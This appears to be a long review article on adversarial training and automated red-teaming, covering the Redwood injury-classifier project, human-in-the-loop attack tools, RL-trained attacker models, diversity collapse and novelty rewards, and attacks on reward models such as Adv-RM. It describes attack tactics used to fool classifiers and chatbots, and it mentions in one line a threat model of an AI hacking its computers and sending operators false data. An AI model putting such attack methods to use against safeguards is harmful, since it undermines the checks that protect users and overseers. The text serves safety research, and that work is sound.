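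Adversarial training slowed attackers more than the tool sped them up. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to break the final classifier, longer than an unaided contractor had needed to break the original. A developer who repeated the cycle of attacks and retraining would have to pay more for each new failure case or keep improving the tools.

The abstract on the NeurIPS conference page still says that adversarial training tripled the time for attackers without tools. In the revised figures, that time rose by a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. The time for attackers with the tool doubled in both versions.

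Redwood Research estimated that a case found with the tool in 13 minutes cost about $8. At the same hourly rate, a case would cost about $12 without the tool. On the final classifier, it would cost about $16 with the tool and $27 without it. Redwood also compared the $8 with the cost of finding a failure by labelling random outputs, which would be about $10,000 because the original classifier let through an injury in about one of every 30,000 ordinary outputs. A reader objected that this comparison overstates the tool's benefit, because people searching without it would also do far better than chance. The later timings support this objection, since most of the thousandfold saving came from having a person search, with or without the tool.

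An unaided person could find a failure in 20 minutes, even though the failure rate was only one in 30,000. An evaluator with a similarly low failure rate may still be unsafe to train a policy against, because training also searches for failures.

We can't tell from the experiment which part of the tool helped. Ziegler (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, says the team did not analyse the individual parts, such as the saliency highlighting. If most of the benefit came from the menu of suggested rewrites, a developer could give outside attackers nearly the same help without giving them the model's weights.

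### Did retraining fix the failures?

A classifier might become harder to attack because it has fewer failures, or because retraining has moved its failures somewhere the attackers haven't looked yet. To find out which, Ziegler and colleagues ran all four classifiers on the rewrites aimed at each one. Contractors could submit only rewrites that the target classifier accepted, so every classifier failed on the rewrites aimed at it, and only its results on rewrites aimed at the others were informative.

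Later classifiers caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier ones, while rewrites aimed at the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. This suggests that retraining mostly removed failures without creating new ones. But contractors wrote all of these rewrites using the same tool, so the test could not detect new failures that they wouldn't find with it.

On ordinary text, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The researchers labelled 100,033 random snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed 2, the classifier trained after the manual round missed 3, and the other two classifiers missed 2 each. The original classifier missed so few that even a test of this size could not have shown an improvement.

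Between them, the four classifiers missed four different snippets, and the researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious. The final classifier caught that snippet, but one example is weak evidence of progress.

The severity of the failures seemed to improve more. One researcher rated ten rewrites aimed at each classifier from 1 to 10, based on how severe the injury was and how clearly the text implied it. The researcher didn't know which classifier each rewrite had fooled. The ratings were somewhat lower for the later classifiers. The worst of the ten against the original classifier mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst against the final one only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

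These ratings depend on the attackers' skill as much as on the classifier's reliability. After about an hour with the same tool, a researcher got the classifier to accept a snippet in which a character unambiguously dies. The researchers attribute this partly to different search methods. If contractors stop finding severe failures, the classifier may have improved, or the contractors may not know how to find the remaining ones.

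### What the researchers later thought went wrong

Redwood Research later added a note to its first report on the project saying that the tone had been too positive. In his reassessment, Ziegler wrote that the team had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but had fallen well short. He gave several explanations, most of them about how the team collected its data.

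The contractors' instructions encouraged borderline examples. Contractors had to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do this was to make the injury vague. In a typical example, the final sentence only implies that someone cut another person's throat the day before. The training data therefore contained few blatant failures, and the classifier continued to make them. Ziegler suggests rewarding contractors for finding severe failures instead.

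Labellers could normally answer "unsure", but a miscommunication with a vendor removed that option from the final test data, so many doubtful snippets were labelled as definite injuries. Some of the successes in the timing experiment may therefore count as evaluator failures only on a generous reading.

Contractors also concentrated on variations of methods that had already worked. Surge AI, which recruited many of them, reports that euphemisms and double negatives failed early on. Attackers did better when they wrote that a character would be hurt unless something happened and then said that it had not, or when they described an injury in poetic language.

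The tool adds little variety to the attacks, because suggestions for replacing single words mostly help an attacker carry out an idea she already has. Ziegler told Filan that contractors relied on a few strategies and had almost certainly missed others.

More frequent retraining might have forced contractors to find new tactics. The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, so they could keep earning money from the same successful tactic for a long time. Ziegler recommends collecting many small batches and retraining after each, which would make familiar tactics stop working sooner. The 20-round experiment on inference data also supports frequent retraining, since attacks on a changing target gave better training data than attacks on a fixed one.

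The classifier also learned surprisingly little from the rewrites. Labellers had judged 79% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the training set to be injurious, but the final classifier gave more than 99% of the rewrites held out for validation a less than 50% chance of an injury. It could still reject many of them because its threshold was so low. For instance, if retraining raises a snippet's score from 0.1% to 1%, the classifier switches from accepting the snippet to rejecting it, even though it still gives the snippet a 99% chance of being harmless.

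Ziegler attributes this poor fit to the small model and to having only about 6,000 adversarial examples, apparently not counting the paraphrases. He also suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the attack. Text edited word by word to lower a score tends to read strangely, and a classifier can learn to flag strange text without getting better at detecting injuries. That would explain why contractors using the same tool needed twice as long while ordinary failures stayed the same. The time also doubled for contractors without the tool, which counts somewhat against this explanation, though people writing by hand had supplied training data too.

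After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the tool to build a more blatant failure in around 40 minutes. In the snippet, a character explicitly dies, and the text then moves on to unrelated material. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, well below its threshold. Contractors needed 26 minutes on average for a much milder failure, so blatant ones did not take much longer for someone who knew how to look.

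A reader of the reassessment gave the same snippet to GPT-3. It missed the injury when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. One of the researchers replied that this was unsurprising because the attack had targeted a different model, and that the important question was how easily someone could attack GPT-3 with the same tools. The reply is right about robustness, but the reader's result somewhat supports using a larger, slower model as the reference judge.

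Ziegler's last criticism is that the task is too unlike the catastrophes that worry the team most. Those would require the AI system to do something skilled, such as hack the computers it runs on and send its operators false data. In the task, injuries can occur in thousands of ways, and a small model will miss some simply because it doesn't understand the text. Its confusion about a vague sentence in a story is weak evidence about whether adversarial training could prevent a catastrophe. The criticism is fair, but it matters less for ordinary reward models, because a policy can exploit their simple misunderstandings.

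### Highlights without suggestions

An earlier study, *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), gave writers highlighting but no menu of replacement words. It recruited them from Quizbowl, a trivia competition in which each question starts with hard clues and gets easier, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The writers tried to write questions that people could answer but a computer could not.

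As a writer typed, the screen showed the computer's five best guesses, the point in the question where it first got the answer right, and the words it was relying on. Writers attacked a search-based system and a neural network. For the neural network, the importance of word i with embedding vᵢ was

(∂f / ∂vᵢ) · vᵢ

where f is the model's score for its prediction. This estimates what would happen if the word disappeared, and unlike the size of the gradient, it has a sign, so it can distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. The search-based system highlighted the words that matched its stored questions.

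The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, and the researchers checked that they were fair. Experienced players correctly answered 89.7% of a sample of 60, compared with 84.2% of 60 ordinary questions, and they answered the adversarial ones earlier. The accuracy of a third model, which no writer had targeted, fell from 54.1% to 32.4% on the questions aimed at the search-based system. Questions aimed at the neural network transferred less well and had little effect on the search-based system.

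The writers also found several kinds of weakness. In a sample of 100 questions, 38 reworded familiar clues, 26 used clues the models had never seen, and 25 required several steps of reasoning, with some questions counted more than once. The last two kinds take much more than replacing a highlighted word with a synonym. The writers knew trivia well and had experience writing questions, so some of the variety probably came from them rather than from the display.

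In interviews, several writers said that the display was most useful for showing them which clues were more common than they had thought. One had mentioned Kraków becoming a free city in a question about the Congress of Vienna, and found that the computer recognised the clue immediately. But the highlighting didn't always help. In one recorded attempt on the neural network, a writer repeatedly edited the highlighted words without fooling it, then gave up.

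Wallace and colleagues compared the adversarial questions with ordinary ones, not with questions the same writers had produced without highlighting. So the study shows that people with this display can find varied and valid failures, but not how many they would have found without it. Neither this study nor the injury-classifier project measured the benefit of saliency itself.

### Suggestions for whole questions

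The evidence about suggestions is better, because another group varied them systematically. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave crowdworkers an assistant for writing questions. The worker read a passage and highlighted an answer, and a language model suggested a complete question to go with it. The worker could accept the suggestion, edit it, ask for another, or ignore it. In some versions, the assistant also suggested the answer.

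The target was a question-answering model already strengthened with adversarial data. The researchers randomly assigned workers to 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 validated questions in each. Three other workers checked each question, and workers trying to fool the target earned a bonus for each confirmed success.

The assistant in the table below was trained on questions from an earlier adversarial project. It ranked the questions it suggested either by the probability it assigned them, highest first, or by how badly the target answered them, worst first. All the workers were trying to fool the target.

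| Help given to the worker | Seconds per question | Questions confirmed to fool the target | Seconds per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| Questions, most likely first | 54.2 | 3.09% | 2,458 |
| Questions, target's worst first | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 |
| Questions and answers, most likely first | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 |
| Questions and answers, target's worst first | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 |

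Bartolo and colleagues report that assistance made workers up to 37% faster and raised the rate of confirmed failures more than fivefold, though in different versions of the task. Workers were fastest when they saw the most likely suggestions first, while rates were highest when they first saw the suggestions the target did worst on. The time per confirmed failure, which reflects both speed and success, fell by a factor of about seven between the first and last rows. At those rates, finding 1,000 failures would take about 186 hours instead of about 1,351.

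The order of the suggestions also had a large effect. In another part of the experiment, workers wrote ordinary questions without seeing the target's answers, using an assistant trained only on ordinary questions. When the assistant offered the most likely suggestions first, 0.62% of the finished questions fooled the target, almost the same as the 0.63% that workers managed without an assistant. The rate rose to 4.02% when the assistant started with the suggestions the target did worst on, more than double the rate for unaided workers who were trying to fool the target. The menu in the injury-classifier project also ranked suggestions by their effect on the target, which is some reason to think that the menu helped more there than the highlighting did.

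A higher yield did not always mean better training data. The researchers trained a new model on each set of 2,000 questions and tested it on several other sets. On a difficult set that people had written to fool BERT, the model trained on unaided adversarial questions scored 34.2 out of 100. The model trained on questions from the version with the highest yield in the table scored 36.2. The version that suggested questions and answers with the most likely first found fewer failures, but the model trained on its questions scored 40.3.

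The assistant's help seems to have made the training data slightly worse, as measured on a broad collection of datasets from other sources. Training on adversarial questions that workers wrote unaided gave a score of 58.8. All 15 versions in which workers had an assistant while trying to fool the target scored lower, between 54.5 and 58.4, though some of these differences are too small to mean much individually. One possible reason for the lower scores is that the suggestions repeated patterns typical of the model that generated them. All of these scores were still higher than the 52.0 from ordinary questions that workers wrote without help.

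Workers asked the assistant for fewer than one suggestion per question on average, though they asked more often when it also supplied answers. Bartolo and colleagues compare working with supplied answers to checking someone else's work, since the worker can keep requesting suggestions until one seems good enough.

Suggesting whole questions saved far more time than suggesting single words, though the tasks and targets differed too much for a direct comparison. Ziegler had proposed a similar change to the injury tool, so that it would fill in longer phrases automatically. As the model writes more of each example, the worker spends more of her time judging its suggestions, and the range of failures found depends more on what the model suggests.

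## How do language models generate failure cases, and why do their attacks become alike?

A language model that suggests questions to crowdworkers can also write questions on its own. Each one costs very little, so a developer can generate hundreds of thousands and keep those that work. But when the developer trains the model to succeed more often, it tends to settle on a few attacks and repeat them, and an evaluator learns little from more copies of the same attack.

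Most of this research attacks chatbots. The attacker writes prompts, the chatbot (the target) answers, and an evaluator scores the answers. An attacker aimed at a reward model writes responses instead of prompts. Both kinds of attacker train on a score, which causes them to repeat similar attacks.

### From prompting to reinforcement learning

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used an attacker model to write questions, a target model to answer them, and a classifier to flag answers as offensive. The attacker and the target were both Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, with different prompts. The target's prompt was polite-sounding and made it act as a chatbot. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

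A developer can make this system search for a different kind of failure by changing the attacker's prompt and the check on replies. To look for leaked phone numbers, the researchers prompted the attacker to write questions that ask for them, and replaced the classifier with a pattern matcher. Of 100,000 questions, 3,206 drew a reply containing a phone number. The researchers typically needed a few minutes to find a prompt for a new kind of failure.

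They tried four ways of generating questions about ordinary topics.

- **Zero-shot prompting.** The attacker continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 of them drew an offensive reply.
- **Few-shot prompting.** The researchers put five of those questions into the prompt as examples, favouring the ones that had worked. If r is the classifier's probability that a reply was offensive, the chance of choosing its question was proportional to e^(r/0.1). A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with r = 0.1.
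- **Supervised training.** The attacker trained for one pass on the zero-shot questions that had worked.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the supervised model, the attacker earned a reward of −log(1 − r) for each question, which rises steeply as the classifier becomes certain. A penalty discouraged it from drifting away from the model it started as.

The table compares them with questions that people wrote to provoke other chatbots. The similarity score, Self-BLEU, measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a text shares with others in its set.

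| Source of questions | Drew an offensive reply | Similarity of wording | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
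| People | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The success rates are out of date, since nobody would now release a chatbot with so little safety training, but the pattern in the table has lasted. Every gain in success came with a loss of diversity. With the weak penalty, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it drew bad replies.

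Prompting did not always reduce diversity. In a second experiment, a much smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters, used few-shot examples chosen even more strictly for success. Its questions drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time and had a similarity of 33.7, making them both more successful and more varied than the human questions. However, 36% of its questions were offensive, up from 5% without examples, and offensive questions tend to get offensive answers.

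People and models also found different failure cases. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, and 37 of those phrases never appeared in the data that people had collected.

All of these figures depend on the classifier, which had at least one flaw. In its training conversations, people always spoke first and were the ones being provocative, so the classifier had apparently learned to associate offence with odd-numbered turns. It flagged 3.5 times fewer of the attacker's questions when the researchers put a "Hello" in front of them.

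### Why success alone narrows the attacks

Many recent attackers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and its arithmetic makes the cause of narrowing easy to see. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request. Each gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

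If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If three of the successes use the same fictional framing and the fourth uses an idea the attacker has never tried, the fourth is far more useful to a developer. But it also gets +1.73, while the familiar framing gets 5.20 in total, three times as much encouragement.

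The formula can even make an attack that works less common. Suppose half the attacks use framing A, which succeeds 30% of the time, and half use framing B, which succeeds 25% of the time. The average reward is 0.275, so A's attacks have an average advantage of about +0.06 and B's about −0.06. As A spreads, the group's average approaches 0.30, and B's average advantage falls to about −0.11. Training therefore removes B even though it still works a quarter of the time.

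In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) similarly describe how training for reward pushes a model to repeat whatever works, since the usual objective doesn't reward looking for anything else. The penalty for drifting preserves diversity by keeping the attacker close to its starting model, which may not be very good at attacking, and it doesn't reward novelty either.

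### Tracing the narrowing through training

Several other things could make attacks converge, such as a target that learns to refuse everything except a few tricks. Tava (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. In each iteration, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a smaller target model responded. The attacker's reward depended only on whether a classifier labeled each attack a success or a failure.

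The experiment ran for 24 iterations in three versions. In the co-trained version, the target trained on successful attacks after every second iteration. In the frozen version, the target never changed. The third version was the same as the co-trained one, except that the attacker trained with half the learning rate.

After each iteration, the attacker also wrote eight attacks on each of 26 separate requests. If d_b(u) is the average embedding distance between the attacks on request b after u iterations, the attacker's diversity retention is

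retention(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

with both sums taken over the requests. A value of 0.5 means that attacks on the same request are half as far apart as they were before training.

| | Co-trained | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 iterations | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 iterations | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks that succeeded after 12 iterations | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
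| Attacks that succeeded after 24 iterations | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

Before training, 4.3% of attacks succeeded. The table gives success rates for individual attacks against the untrained target, so the rates can be compared across versions.

Changing the target delayed the attacker's narrowing by about six iterations but did not prevent it. At iteration 12, the changing target seemed to protect diversity, which would agree with the 20-round experiment on people, whose attacks on a changing model were slightly more varied than attacks on a fixed one. By iteration 24, the co-trained attacker had narrowed almost as much as the one trained against a fixed target. The target trained for only about 12 steps each time, and more thorough retraining might have had a larger effect.

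Halving the learning rate also helped less than the results at iteration 12 suggest. That attacker had kept its diversity mostly because it had not yet learned much. At points in training where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average diversity retention was 0.75 with the halved rate, 0.93 with co-training and 0.68 with the frozen target.

Tava traces the narrowing to the step between the judge's verdict and the attacker's update. Successful attacks were closer together than attacks in general from the first iteration, and also in all 72 updates of three earlier runs. An attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous iteration had succeeded rather than failed. This advantage was about the same just after the target had trained as at other times, so the target's training wasn't stopping the attacks that worked.

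In the last four iterations, a single four-word opening began 83% to 88% of the co-trained attacker's training attacks. Over iterations 7 to 11, the most common opening began 7% to 16%. Late in training, attacks with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for attacks with the common one. If all attacks formed one group and 85% of them used the common opening, the GRPO formula would give the others an average advantage of about −0.17 at these success rates. The values recorded over iterations 17 to 21 were between −0.12 and −0.18.

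Each version ran once, with one random seed. The co-trained and frozen versions were identical for the first two iterations, but their retention already differed by 0.16 at the end of those two, so some of the gap at iteration 12 may be chance. One classifier labelled every attack as a success or failure, and no person checked the labels, so the favoured attacks may have been the best at fooling the classifier rather than the target. Both models are small by current standards. Nobody changed the reward to see whether the narrowing would stop, so the evidence for the explanation is correlational, although the arithmetic gives a good reason to believe it.

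### Paying for novelty

The obvious remedy is to reward attacks for being new. Hong and colleagues trained an attacker π to maximise

E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ starting model) − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x) ]

where x is the attacker's prompt, y is the target's reply, and R is a classifier's toxicity score. The term with λ₀ rewards randomness. B₁ falls as a prompt shares more word sequences with the attacker's earlier prompts, and B₂ falls as its embedding gets more similar to theirs. The λs set how much each term counts. A trick that keeps working earns the same R every time, but its novelty rewards shrink with repetition.

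The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, and the targets had up to 7 billion. It drew at least as many toxic replies as an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were more diverse by both measures. Making the attacker sample more randomly helped much less, since a model can choose randomly among old attacks without writing new ones.

The same attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies that a classifier rated as toxic from Meta's Llama 2 chat, which had scored 0% on an earlier toxicity test. The paper shows four of these, and the replies are strange rather than toxic. In one, Llama 2 chat writes that it cannot become a doctor because it is a language model, and the classifier gave this a 94% chance of being toxic. In another, it writes that college football is not a real activity. A developer could use these evaluator failures to correct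 the classifier, although they are the less dangerous kind, in which harmless text gets a bad score.

*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on an attacker's history encourage diversity at first but less as training continues, possibly because one more repetition barely changes a prompt's average similarity to a very long history. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses the same two kinds of similarity but compares each new success only with earlier successes, and its penalty grows faster as similarity increases.

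The extra reward for diversity has also made training unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding this reward slightly lowered an attacker's success on the kinds of task it had trained on, but raised it on other kinds. The successful attacks were even more varied than those of the untrained model. But when the researchers added the reward to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed for reasons they could not explain, and the attacker hardly ever succeeded.

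### Keeping the best attack of each type

An archive avoids the competition that drives out working attacks. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) set up a grid with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 squares holds one attack. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick an attack from the grid at random.
2. Pick another square to improve, favouring those whose current attacks are weak.
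3. Have a language model rewrite the attack to fit that square's risk and style, and discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send the new attack to the target. A judge model compares the reply with the one that the square's current attack drew, and the attack with the less safe reply takes the square.

A strong role-playing attack can therefore replace only another role-playing attack in the same risk category. The search can also use it to create attacks for other squares. When the researchers prevented this, the search's success rate fell.

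After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked against two of Meta's Llama models. When Samvelyan and colleagues had people label 100 replies, GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, and people agreed with each other 83% of the time. Training a target on the attacks made it more resistant to new ones, including those from another run of the same search.

The judge compares two replies instead of scoring each because scores have a maximum. Once several attacks reach it, the search can no longer rank them by score, and it has also had time to find replies that the scorer overrates.

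The method yields at most one attack per square, so a whole run produces 100 attacks. *RainbowPlus* (2025) instead keeps every attack that passes a quality threshold and differs enough from the others in its square. A more basic limit is that researchers choose the rows and columns beforehand. The search will fill every square on the grid, but nothing directs it toward styles or risks that the grid leaves out.

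### Deciding on the goals first

Language models can easily list many different harmful things that a chatbot might do, but they have more trouble making a chatbot do them. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) therefore separated the two tasks. One model generated thousands of specific goals, each with a yes-or-no question to check whether a reply had met it. An attacker model was then trained to achieve whichever goal it was given.

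The attacker made several attempts at each goal, with its earlier attempts in view, and its reward was a product:

R = R_success × R_goal × R_difference × R_length

R_goal measures how similar the first attempt is to an example attack for the goal. R_difference applies to later attempts and is 1 minus the similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. Because the terms are multiplied together, a successful repeat gets almost no reward. Ignoring the other terms, an attack with a success score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.54 if its similarity to the most similar earlier attempt is 0.4, but only 0.045 if the similarity is 0.95. In the GRPO example, by contrast, the repeat got the same reward as the original.

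The target was GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. OpenAI's moderation classifier determined which attacks succeeded. Diversity in the table is average embedding distance, and style diversity is the same distance after removing the part of the embedding that reflects the goal.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
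| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| With novelty rewards from Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, rewarded for differences in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Training attackers only for success removed more than 90% of the diversity. Separate goals and repeated attempts recovered over half of it but moderately reduced success. Results varied a good deal between runs, with a margin of ±42 percentage points over three runs for the success rate of the attacker rewarded for novelty.

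Success in this table means only that the moderation classifier flagged the reply. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies met the assigned goals, the attackers that made several attempts succeeded 3% of the time, and the single-attempt version 15%. Half of R_success came from the moderation classifier and half from meeting the goal. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the classifier, which was easier, so much of the intended variety in goals never reached the target model.

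This did not happen with prompt injection, where meeting the assigned goal was the only way to succeed. The attackers that made several attempts succeeded 42% of the time, or 35% with the style reward, compared with 2% for prompting alone. So the method works much better when success is measured only by whether the attack meets its goal.

A developer can also plan the goals from the top down. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started with eight broad risks and used GPT-4 to divide them into 71 areas, 274 groups and 2,255 specific topics. Another model then wrote about 128,000 questions in six styles, or roughly 57 for each topic. The system sampled a topic more often when it had fewer questions than the others. It didn't choose questions by whether they succeeded, so it didn't narrow them to the kinds of attack that work best.

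The even spread revealed weaknesses that a narrower test would have missed. On a safety scale from 0 to 100, Llama 2 chat scored 97 on questions about unethical behaviour and 96 on crime, but only 76 on environmental and social ethics and 78 on professional advice in fields like medicine and law.

Untargeted questions are often easy to resist, so Zhang and colleagues used them as openings and had a second model continue the conversation. They trained this model on attacks that Anthropic's workers had written. Most of the targets became less safe with each turn.

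A taxonomy has finer categories than a grid, but it also misses any attack outside them, however many questions the model writes. GPT-4 wrote most of this taxonomy by analogy with an existing list of social biases. A taxonomy for a reward model would also have to list the ways a bad answer can look good, rather than harmful topics.

### When distance is not diversity

Nearly all of these results measure diversity by the distance between text embeddings. An embedding mostly captures what a text is about, but a developer usually wants to know how an attack works.

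Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, measured the difference. They generated attacks on 50 harmful requests using known strategies, and compared the embeddings in pairs. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, the average similarities were:

| | Same strategy | Different strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Same request | 0.717 | 0.649 |
| Different request | 0.347 | not reported |

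Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.07, while changing the request lowered it by 0.37. With other combinations of embedding model and strategy list, the reductions were 0.09 to 0.13 for the strategy and 0.28 to 0.31 for the request.

These numbers can make an attacker with fewer tricks look more diverse. If one attacker uses a single trick on 50 requests and another uses 50 tricks on a single request, the average distance (1 minus similarity) is about 0.65 for the first and 0.35 for the second, so the first looks nearly twice as diverse.

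Comparing only attacks on the same request, as Tava did, avoids this mistake. Another solution, used by Beutel and colleagues, is to remove the topic from each attack's embedding before measuring distances. They find the directions in which the embeddings of all the goals in a batch vary, then remove those directions from the attack's embedding. What remains should mostly reflect style, though it can include anything else unrelated to the goal.

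Length also distorts the distances between attacks. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. But in the co-trained version of Tava's experiment, the average attack grew from 221 to 311 characters, which seems to have made attacks look more alike. Among attacks of similar length, retention at iteration 24 was 0.68 instead of 0.55.

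Counting words or strategies isn't enough to tell whether attacks are becoming alike. The attacks in Tava's experiment showed no narrowing when measured by the overlap of three-word sequences, because even very similar attacks rarely share exact phrases. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the mix of strategies became more even over time while attacks within each strategy became much more alike.

Attacks can also score higher on diversity and still look alike to a reader. In the comparison on GPT-4 Turbo, Beutel and colleagues describe the attacks from the attacker with novelty rewards as "fairly uniform to the human eye", although its diversity score was four times that of the attacker trained only for success.

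Song and colleagues reward two kinds of variety. One reward goes to attacks that use strategies rare in their training group. The other goes to attacks that differ from their neighbours after the system has removed the topic from the embeddings. This second reward discourages the attacker from reusing one template under several strategy names. An attack qualifies for either reward only if it is effective enough.

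The resulting attacker succeeded on 98.8% of requests within ten tries against the model it had trained on, and its diversity score was 2.1 times that of the rival with a similar success rate. Against three newer models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct working strategies as the strongest rivals. The researchers counted these with a separate list of strategies, which is more convincing evidence than a higher score on the measure used in training. The most effective strategies also differed between targets, so an attacker that has learned to exploit only one model's weakness may be poorly prepared to find another's.

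Even a count of strategies doesn't measure how many flaws the attacker has found in the target, because attacks with different strategies may exploit the same mistake and nearly identical attacks may exploit different ones. A more direct test would be to retrain the target on some of the strategies and see whether the others still work. If they stop working, the strategies all exploited the same weakness.

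## How can a model be trained to attack a reward model?

A model can be trained to attack a chatbot using an evaluator's judgments. When the evaluator is the target, its scores alone don't show whether an attack worked, because a high score may mean either that the reward model overrates the response or that the response is good.

People could label every attempt as good or bad, but reinforcement learning needs far more labels than they can supply, so researchers have looked for other ways to tell bad responses from good ones. Some compare the target with another model, since a large disagreement suggests that one of the two is wrong. Others set up the task so that the label is known before the attacker starts writing, or use only problems whose answers a program can check.

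### A reward for disagreement

In 2022, during the injury-classifier project, Redwood Research tried training two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarding a language model for writing snippets on which they gave very different answers. At least one classifier had to be wrong about any such snippet, so the language model could learn to attack them without human labels.

The attempt mostly failed. The classifiers often disagreed because one had wrongly flagged a harmless snippet, but the team wanted injuries that a classifier had missed. The attacker's writing also became repetitive, as often happens when an attacker is trained only to succeed. The team didn't pursue the idea or collect rigorous data on it.

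The reward for disagreement is the same whichever classifier is wrong, so the attacker learns to produce whichever kind of disagreement is easiest to find. For these classifiers, that was almost certainly the false alarm. In the project's test on ordinary text, the original classifier rejected about 25,000 harmless snippets and accepted 2 injurious ones. Much of that imbalance comes from its very strict threshold. The attacker trained on differences between scores, so the imbalance it faced was probably less extreme.

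### Choosing which model should be wrong

Bukharin and colleagues solved this problem in 2025 by deciding in advance which model should be wrong. In their method, Adv-RM, the attacker writes responses to ordinary prompts, and two reward models score them. One is the target, with score R₁, and the other is a comparison model, with score R₂. Both scores are on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. For a response y to a prompt x, the attacker's reward is

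R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)  if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C  otherwise

T(x) is the average score the target gives to responses from the attacker's starting model on the same prompt. C is a constant large enough that a response below this threshold always earns less than one above it. The researchers set C to 25 and tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

The following invented scores show how the reward works when λ is 10 and the threshold is 0.

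| Response | Target's score | Comparison model's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 − 8 = −7 |
| Only the target likes it | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 + 20 = 20.5 |
| Only the comparison model likes it | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 − 25 = −25.5 |
| Neither likes it | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.3 − 25 = −25.3 |

A reward for disagreement alone would be almost as high for the third response as for the second, since the scores differ by 2.0 for the third and 2.5 for the second. Adv-RM gives a high reward only to the second, which the target overrates if the comparison model is right.

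The large λ keeps the attacker from looking for responses that both models score very highly but by different amounts. If λ were 1, a response scoring 3.0 from the target and 1.5 from the comparison model would earn 1.5, while one scoring 0.5 and −0.8 would earn 1.3. With λ at 10, they earn −12 and 8.5. Once a response passes the threshold, the attacker therefore gains little by raising the target's score further and much more by lowering the comparison model's score.

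Bukharin and colleagues tested these choices by removing them one at a time. The full method succeeded 93% of the time under a strict definition of success. The rate fell to 16% when both models had equal weight. It fell to zero without the threshold, presumably because the attacker could then get the highest reward by writing responses that both models scored very low.

### From attacks to training pairs

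Adv-RM keeps only the responses from the attacker's training that pass two tests. A response must score above the threshold, and its value of R₁ − λR₂ must be at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If these values were normally distributed, about one ordinary response in 40 would pass the second test. Without this filter, the success rate fell from 93% to 73%.

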